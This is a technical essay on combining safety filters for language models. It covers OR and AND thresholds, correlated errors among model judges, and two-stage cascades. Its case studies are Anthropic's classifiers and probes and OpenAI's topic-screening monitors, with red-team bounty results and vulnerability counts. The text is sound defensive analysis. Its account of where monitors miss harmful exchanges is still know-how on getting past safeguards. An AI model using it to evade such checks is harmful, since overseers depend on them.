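Filters that are tuned separately and then connected with OR or AND usually have the wrong thresholds for the combined system, because each threshold was chosen for a filter that makes the final decision alone. This is still the simplest way to build a system.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A developer has two equally good filters that err independently, and wants a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each filter's scores follow one bell curve for harmless exchanges and another for harmful ones, with the harmful mean four standard deviations higher.

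| Arrangement | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One filter at 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.82 |
| OR, each filter tuned to 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| OR, each retuned to 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.94 |
| AND, each filter tuned to 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| AND, each retuned to 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| Sum of the two scores, one threshold | 0.1% | 0.995 |

If each filter is tuned separately to the permitted false positive rate, OR produces twice that rate and AND produces a thousandth of it. When both rules are retuned to the same false positive rate, AND catches more harm than OR, though OR could catch more with other score distributions. Only while the thresholds stay fixed is OR the rule for recall and AND the rule for precision, as developers often think of them.

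The right threshold for a filter depends on when its verdict can change the combined result. Suppose a developer combines filter B with a new filter whose scores are calibrated, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Used alone, the new filter should flag anything with odds of harm above 1 to 100, a threshold of about 0.01. Under the OR rule, its verdict matters only when B has not flagged the exchange, which divides the odds of harm by about 6.7. The threshold therefore rises to odds of 6.7 to 100, or about 0.06. Under the AND rule, its verdict matters only when B has flagged the exchange, which multiplies the odds by 425. The threshold therefore falls to odds of 1 to 42,500, or about 0.00002.

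B's own threshold depends on the new filter in the same way, so the two thresholds have to be chosen together. In *Optimal Detection and Performance of Distributed Sensor Systems*, Reibman and Nolte (1987) treat the detectors and the combining rule as one problem, which leads to a set of coupled equations. A developer with two or three filters can avoid the equations by scoring labelled exchanges with all of them and trying every combination of thresholds. A hundred settings for each of two filters give only 10,000 pairs. When there are few harmful examples, the best pair may have come out ahead by chance, so the developer should measure it again on exchanges not used in the search.

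Guarantees for individual filters don't carry over to the combined system. If each of two filters has a 5% chance of exceeding its false positive budget, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10%. Under the OR rule, the system's false positive rate is never more than the sum of the filters' rates, even when their errors are correlated. So if each of n filters stays within a budget of α/n, the system stays within α on the same traffic. A better method is to fix how the scores combine, treat the combined score as one filter, and calibrate its threshold on fresh data with the rule by Tong and colleagues.

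Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards that blocked a prompt if any member did. They set each of the four members that had a threshold to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, so together those four could block at most 4% of them. But the stack refused 83% of the study's harmless test prompts. Setting thresholds separately explains only part of this, since the 1% rate did not hold on other harmless prompts and the remaining three members had no threshold. Even an estimate that combined each member's measured performance predicted only 60%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a member that alters the prompt also changes what later members examine, so measuring the members separately can't replace measuring the whole stack.

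## Choosing filters whose errors do not overlap

The combined figures so far assume that filters A, B and C err independently. If they err on the same exchanges, that can remove most of the benefit of adding another filter. A developer therefore needs to know which exchanges each filter gets wrong, as well as how often it errs.

### What correlation does to OR and AND

Let q₁ and q₂ be the miss rates of two filters, so that q = 1 − R, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a harmful exchange is

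q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1−q₁)q₂(1−q₂))

The first term is the chance that both filters miss the same item if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. For filters B and C, whose miss rates are 0.15 and 0.30, the square root is 0.164.

| ρ between misses | Harmful exchanges both miss, of 1,000 | B's 150 misses that C catches | Recall of B OR C | Recall of B AND C |
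|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 105 | 0.955 | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 78 | 72 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.39 | 109 | 41 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 127 | 23 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.64 | 150 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the OR rule's recall is barely above B's 0.85. The correlation between these two filters can't exceed 0.64, so 0.5 is already close to the point where C misses everything that B misses and adds nothing to recall.

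The same formula gives the chance that both filters flag a harmless exchange, with false positive rates in place of miss rates. A correlation of only 0.2 on harmless exchanges raises the false alarms of B AND C from about one to about 200 in the million exchanges, because B also flags 40% of C's 500 false alarms. With ρ at 0.5 for misses, the precision of B AND C falls from 0.998 to about 0.77.

Overlapping errors can sometimes help. When two filters miss the same exchanges, they also catch more of the same ones, which raises the AND rule's recall. When they raise the same false alarms, the OR rule produces fewer in total, about 2,300 instead of 2,500 in this example. A filter's ideal partner under OR has different misses but the same false alarms, and the reverse holds under AND, so a single measure of how "diverse" two filters are can't show which filters pair well under each rule.

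To estimate ρ, a developer runs both filters on the same labelled items. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give the formula in counts. Of the harmful items, let a be the number both filters catch, d the number both miss, and b and c the numbers that only one or only the other catches. Then

ρ = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d))

The row for 0.5 in the table corresponds to a = 677, b = 173, c = 23 and d = 127. The developer should calculate the correlation separately for harmful and harmless items, because on real traffic a correlation calculated over all items would mostly describe the false alarms.

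Wrong labels make the correlation look too high. If 5% of the items labelled harmful are really harmless, both filters will usually pass them. Each item that both pass will then count as a shared miss, and two independent filters with the miss rates of B and C would appear to have a ρ of about 0.15.

Some correlation arises because some harmful exchanges are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of them are blatant and half are disguised. B catches 98% of the blatant ones and 72% of the disguised ones, while C catches 95% and 45%. Their overall recalls are still 0.85 and 0.70. Even if their errors are independent within each half, ρ is 0.2 over all harmful exchanges, because nearly all of each filter's misses are disguised exchanges.

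### Shared errors among language models

Many filters are language models, and several studies have measured how often such models err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language puzzles. In two of the sets, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

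Kohli converts this average, ρ̄, into a number of effective votes, which is the number of independent models that would provide as much information as k correlated ones:

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ̄)

For the nine models, the result is 2.2. Adding more models can't raise it above 1/ρ̄, which is 2.6 at this level of correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent models of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote beat the best single model on only one dataset, by a negligible 0.2 points. On another, it scored 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%.

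Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators, so many of the "correct" answers are debatable. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected. But differences in human disagreement explained only about 7% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent voters on the main dataset, and at most about a third on any dataset in a finer analysis.

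Other panels show a similar loss. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, used 21 judges, made by giving different prompts to models from several families. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and all 21 together provided about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so combining judges can help even when the number of effective votes is low. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed fully explained the shared errors.

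There is a theoretical limit as well. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that every model has accuracy α and that a shared hidden factor makes some questions hard for all of them. If r is the correlation that this factor creates between the models' hidden scores, then even the best rule applied to infinitely many models has an error rate of

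Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 85% and r at 0.5, the floor is about 7%. (r is larger than the ρ one would measure between the models' errors, so the two aren't interchangeable.) The OR rule can push misses below such a floor by adding filters indefinitely, but only by flagging more and more harmless exchanges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, comparing several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

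These percentages can't serve as ρ for filters, because a filter has only two possible verdicts, so two filters that are both wrong about an item always agree. But the comparisons between models are still informative. After allowing for other factors, models from the same developer agreed on errors only 2 percentage points more often than models from different developers on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. Buying filters from different companies may therefore reduce overlap less than one would hope. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

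More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose from the weakest group to the strongest. Their similarity measure corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency, which equals ρ when two filters have the same error rate.

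These studies give a plausible range for ρ, although none of them tested content filters and most of the models are now at least a generation old. At Kohli's average of 0.39, the OR rule applied to B and C would have a recall of 0.89, so C would add 4 points instead of the 10 it would add if the two filters' errors were independent. Errors may overlap less between filters that work in different ways, as Cunningham and colleagues found for a probe and a separate classifier.

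### Whether diversity predicts a better combination

Long before language models, researchers on classifier ensembles tried choosing classifiers by their diversity, for instance by picking the set with the lowest average ρ, and the results were disappointing. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of diversity, including ρ. In simulations where all the classifiers were about equally accurate and every pair overlapped to about the same degree, all ten measures had rank correlations above 0.93 with the gain from majority voting.

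The relationship weakened once pairs of classifiers could differ in how much their errors overlapped. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed every possible team of three classifiers that were each right on 18 of 30 items, and for most measures the rank correlation fell to about 0.5. In one team, the errors had a slightly negative average correlation, which ought to be ideal, but the majority vote was right on only 17 items.

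Kuncheva and Whitaker also built 14,700 teams of three real classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours. Among these teams, the rank correlation between average ρ and the majority vote's gain over its best member was only −0.21, and the best of the ten measures reached 0.38. The gains were small, which makes them hard to predict, but they point out that practical problems are likely to be of this kind. They concluded that diversity is a sound aim, but that nobody had yet found a measure of it that helps build better ensembles.

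One of their examples shows how a diversity score can mislead. Two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the majority vote is always right. One of the ten measures gives this team the maximum diversity score. If a copy of the third classifier replaces one of the good ones, the score stays at its maximum, but the majority vote is always wrong.

In a related study, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two of ten measures correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of majority voting. One was the double-fault measure, the share of items that both classifiers get wrong. This did not surprise them, because the measure is indirectly connected to accuracy.

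For two safety filters, the double-fault measure equals the miss rate of the OR rule when calculated on harmful items alone, and the false positive rate of the AND rule when calculated on harmless items alone. A developer who has the labelled data needed to calculate a diversity score can calculate the combination's error rates from the same data, and so has little reason to use the score as a substitute.

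### Selecting filters from a pool

A developer with a pool of candidates can proceed as follows:

1. Run every candidate on the same labelled exchanges and record each verdict, not only the totals.
2. Discard any filter with lower recall and a higher false positive rate than another, unless it errs on different exchanges.
3. Count what each remaining candidate would add to the filters already chosen.
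4. If the pool is small, try every small set of filters with every sensible rule. If it is large, add one filter at a time.
5. Measure the winning combination again on labelled exchanges that played no part in the search.

When only one filter will run, it is always safe to discard a filter that has worse error rates of both kinds than another. In a combination, such a filter may still be valuable. Suppose the developer already runs B and wants to add one filter with the OR rule. The pool also contains filter D, which has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.3%, both worse than B's. D errs independently of B, while C's errors correlate with B's at 0.5 for misses and 0.2 for false positives.

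| Filter added to B | Its own F2 | Extra catches | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch | Total error, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 17,000 |
| C | 0.67 | 23 | about 300 | 13 | 15,000 |
| D | 0.51 | 120 | about 3,000 | 25 | 8,000 |

C has the highest F1 and F2 but adds the fewest catches, because B already detects most of what C detects. F-beta evaluates a filter on all harmful exchanges, but the value of adding a filter under OR depends on how it performs on the exchanges that the current set passes, which here include only 150 harmful ones. C catches 70% of all harmful exchanges but only 15% of those 150. It adds few false alarms per extra catch, so it is still the better addition if a miss is less than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, D is better.

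Under the AND rule, the developer would instead count the false alarms a candidate filter removes and the catches it loses. Both counts come directly from the recorded verdicts.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently, the best set of a given size consists of the most accurate models. They conclude that when choosing the most accurate models fails, correlation is the only cause. Their proof assumes that the two classes are equally common and that each model errs equally often on both, which is rarely true of safety filters. Filter A is by far the least accurate of the three original filters, yet even with independent errors, A AND B has a higher F1 and F2 than B and C combined with either OR or AND.

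To choose among correlated models, Turkmen and colleagues add one at a time, always picking the one that adds the most information about the correct answer, given the models already chosen. On two sets of exam-style questions and one of film reviews, this gave better results than picking the most accurate models. In their formula, shared errors can increase a model's contribution, because knowing how the other models err helps to interpret their answers. For example, a filter that flags the same harmless news articles as B, but few harmful exchanges, would help identify which of B's flags to ignore. A trained combiner could use such a filter this way, but OR and AND can't.

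Adding one filter at a time can also miss the best combination. If the three original filters err independently and the developer is maximising F2, the search starts with C, which has the highest score alone. The best partner for C is A, under the AND rule, with an F2 of 0.71. A AND B scores 0.82, but the search never tests it because C is already in the set. With eight filters, it is easy to try every combination of up to three. There are 8 single filters, 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. Testing OR and AND for the pairs, and OR, AND and majority voting for the sets of three, gives 232 combinations in total. Trying several thresholds for each filter would add many more.

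Such a search easily overfits when there are few harmful examples. Suppose all 232 combinations have a true recall of 0.85, and the developer tests them on 100 harmful exchanges. If their results were independent, the highest-scoring combination would typically score about 0.94. With 1,000 harmful exchanges, it would score about 0.88. Combinations that share filters have similar results, so the highest score would be inflated by less than this, but it would still be too high on average. The developer therefore needs the fresh exchanges in the last step, and must not repeat the search and reuse them if the result is disappointing.

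Estimates of what a filter adds are even less certain than estimates of recall, because they depend only on the harmful examples that the existing filter misses. In a test with 100 harmful exchanges, B would miss about 15, and C might catch 2 of those. The 95% confidence interval for C's recall on B's misses would run from about 2% to 40%. If two candidates catch 5 and 7 of the 15, the test hasn't shown which is better. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by collecting more exchanges of the kind that B misses, as long as the final measurement uses a representative sample.

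### A comparison on medical queries

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tests four filters on the same queries, which makes the results easier to compare than figures from different benchmarks. The test set has 1,100 high-risk medical queries, on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdose, and 1,000 harmless questions from medical licensing exams. However, the appendix gives lower false positive rates than the main results, and for two filters the stated recall doesn't match the number of queries blocked.

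| Filter | Recall, as stated | Recall, from the counts | False positive rate, main results | False positive rate, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 94.9% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 96.6% | 3.8% | not given |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 46.0% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Granite Guardian has higher recall and a lower false positive rate than ShieldGemma according to the counts and the main results, so its F-beta is higher at every β and prevalence. According to the stated percentages, however, no filter in the main results beats another on both measures, so every ranking depends on β.

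Some of these rankings hold for any β that a developer would realistically choose. By the stated percentages, Llama Guard catches about one more of the 1,100 harmful queries than ShieldGemma. At a prevalence of 0.1%, Llama Guard would score higher only if β were above 140, even with the false positive rates from the main results, which are more favorable to it. If the counts are correct instead, Llama Guard's recall is nearly four points higher than ShieldGemma's, and β would only have to exceed about 22.

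The choice between ShieldGemma and OpenAI's endpoint depends much more on β and prevalence. On the benchmark's own mix of queries, about half of which are harmful, ShieldGemma has the higher F-beta for any β above 0.2. At 0.1% prevalence, it has the higher F-beta only if β exceeds about 3.1 with the appendix's false positive rates, or 6.5 with those in the main results. Each extra harmful query it catches at that prevalence would add about 23 false alarms with the appendix's rates, or 97 with the main results' rates. A developer who considered a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm couldn't choose between the two filters without knowing which rates are correct.

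Li and colleagues suggest adding OpenAI's endpoint to another filter because it blocks almost nothing harmless. This would help only if the endpoint catches harmful queries that the other filter misses, and they don't report how many queries any two filters both missed. Going by its stated recall, ShieldGemma misses about 16 of the harmful queries, and the endpoint might catch all of them or none. About 40% of the queries have a professional or forensic framing, which Li and colleagues suspect the endpoint handles particularly badly. If most of the queries ShieldGemma misses also have this framing, the endpoint would add very little.

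The benchmark does show how much the endpoint's blocks overlap with the protected model's own refusals. Li and colleagues measured how often three general-purpose models gave unsafe answers to the harmful queries, with and without the endpoint as an input filter. The last column shows how often each model would give unsafe answers if the endpoint blocked 46% of the queries that the model answers unsafely, the same share as for harmful queries overall.

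| Model | Unsafe answers, no filter | Unsafe answers, with OpenAI's endpoint | Expected without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 22.9% | 21.0% |

For Llama, the endpoint blocked 506 harmful queries without reducing the rate of unsafe answers, presumably because the model would have refused those queries anyway. For Mistral, which refuses far less often, the same filter removed about two fifths of the unsafe answers. A developer choosing an input filter for a model should therefore test it on the harmful queries that the model answers.

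## Two-stage filters: a cheap screen followed by a careful check

The combining rules so far require running every filter on every exchange. A keyword list or a probe takes little compute, but running a language model on all of a service's traffic can take a lot. A cascade reduces the compute needed by running a low-compute filter on every exchange and a more careful filter only on the exchanges the first one flags.

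### How a cascade works

In the simplest cascade, the first filter, or screen, scores every exchange. Exchanges that score below its threshold go through, and the system escalates the rest to a second filter, which blocks them or lets them through. The cascade blocks an exchange only if both filters flag it, so it follows the AND rule. It gives the same verdicts as running both filters on everything, but the second filter checks far fewer exchanges.

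If the first filter costs c₁ per exchange and the second costs c₂, the expected cost per exchange is

c₁ + e·c₂

where e is the share of exchanges escalated. For a screen with recall R₁ and false positive rate f₁, e = πR₁ + (1−π)f₁, where π is the prevalence. When harm is rare, e is almost equal to f₁, so the screen's false alarms account for nearly all of the second filter's work. The cascade is cheaper than running the second filter on everything as long as c₁ is below (1−e)c₂.

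Suppose keyword list A screens every exchange and classifier B checks only the ones A flags. Checking an exchange takes 1 unit of compute with A and 100 with B. A flags 5.09% of the million exchanges, so the cascade uses an average of about 6.1 units per exchange, instead of the 100 needed to run B on everything. If the two filters err independently, the cascade's recall is 0.81, the same as for A AND B, compared with 0.85 for B alone.

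The lost catches are exchanges that B, the second filter, would have flagged but never examined. The final recall can't be higher than the screen's, however good B is. Developers therefore set the two thresholds with different aims. A false alarm by the screen triggers one extra check, which the user may not notice, but a miss by the screen is final, so the first threshold should be low to favour recall. A false alarm by B blocks a harmless user, so the second threshold has to protect precision.

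The next table shows the drawbacks of lowering the first filter's threshold. It replaces A with a small classifier whose scores follow two bell curves 3.3 standard deviations apart, one for harmless exchanges and one for harmful ones. At one threshold, this classifier has the same error rates as A. B is still the second filter, and the two filters' errors are still independent.

| Screen's false positive rate | Share escalated | Screen's recall | Cascade's recall | False alarms | Cost per exchange |
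|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 200 | 11.1 |
| 20% | 20.1% | 0.99 | 0.84 | 400 | 21.1 |
| No screen, B alone | – | – | 0.85 | 1,998 | 100 |

Raising the screen's false positive rate from 1% to 5% adds about 400 checks by B for each extra catch. Raising it from 5% to 10% adds about 2,100, and from 10% to 20% about 7,800. A developer can accept these extra checks much more readily than the same number of mistaken refusals, because B clears all but about one in 500 of the harmless exchanges it checks. But beyond some point, the computing time would probably do more good elsewhere, for example in a better second filter.

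B's threshold should also be lower than when B works alone, as under any AND rule. Even the cascade with the loosest screen produces only a fifth as many false alarms as B originally did alone, so lowering B's threshold may recover more catches than the screen lost.

It also helps if both filters miss the same harmful exchanges, because a screen doesn't lower recall if it misses only what the second filter would have missed anyway. To judge a screen, a developer should therefore take the harmful exchanges that the second filter catches and measure what share of them the screen escalates. That share can be much higher or lower than the screen's recall on all harmful exchanges.

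### Anthropic's two separate classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system Anthropic published under that name, which has an input classifier and an output classifier. Either can block, so the pair follows the OR rule and is not a cascade. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

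Anthropic built a prototype designed for robustness and paid outsiders to try to defeat it (red-teaming). About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their reports contained answers to all ten questions about CBRN weapons with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

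In a test on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, 14% of attempts succeeded when the model had only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attempts that got past the input classifier, even though the prompts came from people who were trying to beat both.

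For a more practical version, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons. Its researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall among those that met several limits on the whole system's false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer WildChat conversations. An OR rule requires this joint tuning because false positives from either classifier count toward the same limits.

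The guarded model refused over 95% of test attempts of types not included in the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals depends heavily on what the constitution covers. With the broader CBRN constitution, the improved methods had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

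### Anthropic's two cascades

For the next generation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with the exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. It used about 50% more computing than their implementation of the previous generation, because a larger model now had to read the answers. They turned to cascades to reduce the amount of computing.

In the first cascade, the second filter was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The screen was a model about a third of its size and cost. The researchers set the second filter's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone. They set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. About 10% of traffic then went to the second filter.

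With c₂ as the unit, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second filter on everything. The screen accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper. Escalating less would save little, because the screen would still use a third as much compute as the second filter even if nothing were escalated.

The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from the updated second filter, which runs on more efficient software and alone used a third as much computing as the old one. The cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 2.3, so some of the published figures are probably rough.

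For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the screen with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The probe costs almost nothing, so the total cost is close to e·c₂. The system works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its answer.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
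3. The system combines the two logits into a final score, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses the exchange if this score is too high.

The production version differs from a plain AND rule because its last step still counts the probe's score after escalation. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the system escalates at a probe logit of −1 and refuses at a final score of 2. An exchange that barely reaches escalation is then refused only if the classifier's logit is at least about 5.7, which is a 99.7% probability of harm. If the probe logit is 3, a classifier logit of about 0.8, or 69%, is enough.

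Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked about a hundred times as much traffic.

The production system used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation, about an eighth as much as the first cascade, and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. An offline experiment on red-teaming data suggested that larger reductions were possible. In that experiment, a cascade of probe and classifier let through fewer harmful exchanges than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. If the probe uses almost no computing, that means escalating about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic escalates more than five times that share in production, presumably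 to protect recall.

### Training a probe to screen answers in progress

A probe that scores an unfinished answer is harder to train than one that scores a complete text. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but harm may appear only near the end. If two exchanges begin identically but only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

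Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They weighted each position in the text by the probe's harm score there, so that harmless-looking openings of harmful exchanges had almost no influence on training. This weighting also heavily penalises a high score in a harmless exchange, which matters because a single alarm can stop an answer. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. Either change alone reduced the share of harmful exchanges that got through, and using both reduced it most.

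Reading every layer of the model also helped. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attempts in about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from people whose work was not in the training data. At the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, it did better than the small screen from the first cascade and almost as well as the Haiku classifier.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two separate classifiers, even though the second pair takes more compute. To explain this, the researchers compared how the filters ranked the same red-teaming exchanges by how suspicious they looked. The rank correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two separate classifiers. The probe therefore seems to use evidence that a model reading the text does not, even though all three learned from largely the same examples.

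A rank correlation over all the exchanges doesn't directly show whether two filters miss the same exchanges. The combination's lower miss rate is better evidence on this, even with weights tuned on the test data.

The low correlation is also a drawback at the escalation step, because the more the two filters disagree, the more exchanges the probe will pass that the classifier would have caught. A low escalation threshold limits this loss by sending more exchanges to the classifier, so the ensemble's benefit depends partly on running these extra checks.

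### How much the comparison of systems proves

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is high-risk if a single method obtains answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. They ranked the four systems by the number of these vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming attempts, and the production cascade came first. But the counts are very small. The table gives exact 95% intervals, which treat each vulnerability as an independent, rare event.

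| System | Computing, relative to the previous generation | Refusals on production traffic | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
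| Production cascade | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

All four intervals overlap. If the production cascade were no more robust than the previous generation, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time. The first cascade and the exchange classifier have almost the same measured rate, which the paper describes as a match. But the cascade had only five findings and the exchange classifier two, so the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from one-sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's.

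The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were only as robust as the previous generation, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 4.5% of the time, so there is moderate evidence that they are better as a group. All three check an answer together with the request. The data provide little evidence about whether cascading reduces robustness.

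Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one skilled person can find several related vulnerabilities. The tests also differed in which models the systems guarded. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave red-teamers practice questions. The count of attempts includes only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the denominator depends partly on the filter under test.

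The paper also reports that the first vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the first in any other system. This comparison favours whichever system had the fewest findings, because a system with 13 findings has more chances of a quick one than a system with a single finding.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a method for getting all eight questions answered under either cascade. Experts outside the programme did find such methods for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find one in 1,736 hours of testing the production system therefore does not show that no such method exists.

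The refusal rates come from far more data. Cunningham and colleagues' table gives a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, measured on production traffic with a CBRN constitution, so the production system's 0.05% is a reduction of about a third. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which suggests an almost eightfold reduction. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, using classifiers for chemical weapons. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the production system did.

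None of these figures is a measure of precision, which equals prevalence times recall, divided by the refusal rate. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with CBRN weapons, and the system caught 90% of them with a refusal rate of 0.05%, precision would be about 2%. For half of the refusals to be correct, about one exchange in 3,600 would have to be harmful.

Scientists may also receive most of the mistaken refusals. When the researchers calibrated the probe and the classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. In a cascade, the second filter can clear many of these requests, so most of the extra false alarms only use computing time. But the probe supplies more than half of the final score, so some of its bias probably remains in the refusals. The refusal rate could be 0.05% overall but much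 higher among chemists or biologists, who make up a small share of users.

### Screening by topic

A cheap screen can look for a topic instead of harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer, describes a screen that checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model then checks whether the content falls into a restricted category of biological threat. The system checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers this way.

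| Tier | What it looks for | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Any biology content | Resembles production traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons content and risky dual-use help | Deliberately difficult cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

OpenAI chose the first threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95, and says it prioritized recall over precision throughout. The screen's precision of 0.737 matters little, because a wrongly escalated conversation only leads to an extra check. With a recall of 0.960, the screen escalates about 1.3 items (0.960/0.737) for every item that is really about biology. If 2% of traffic were about biology, the reasoning monitor would examine about 2.6% of traffic.

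Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but the system would catch that share of harmful biology content only if both figures described the same harmful items. The screen's recall is for all biology content, most of which is harmless, and the harmful part could be easier or harder to recognise as biology. The monitor's recall comes from a test set that includes cases an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests may well be higher. Its precision also depends on that test set's mix of harmful and harmless items, so it can't be applied to live traffic.

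It is easier to tell whether a text is about biology than whether it is dangerous, so a small, fast model can screen for the topic with high recall. But the more common the topic is, the more traffic the screen escalates. On a service for biologists, it would escalate nearly everything and save almost no computation. A screen for harm, like Anthropic's, could still clear most of that traffic, but it would have to make finer distinctions and would probably miss more dangerous content.

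By September 2026, the design had more parts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cybersecurity as well as biological and chemical threats. The first tier now combines an updated version of the older kind of classifier with topical classifiers that read the model's activations, and it escalates content if any of them flags it. This OR rule suits a screen because it raises the ceiling on recall, and the extra false alarms go to the second tier. The second tier is a model trained specifically to classify content under the safety policy.

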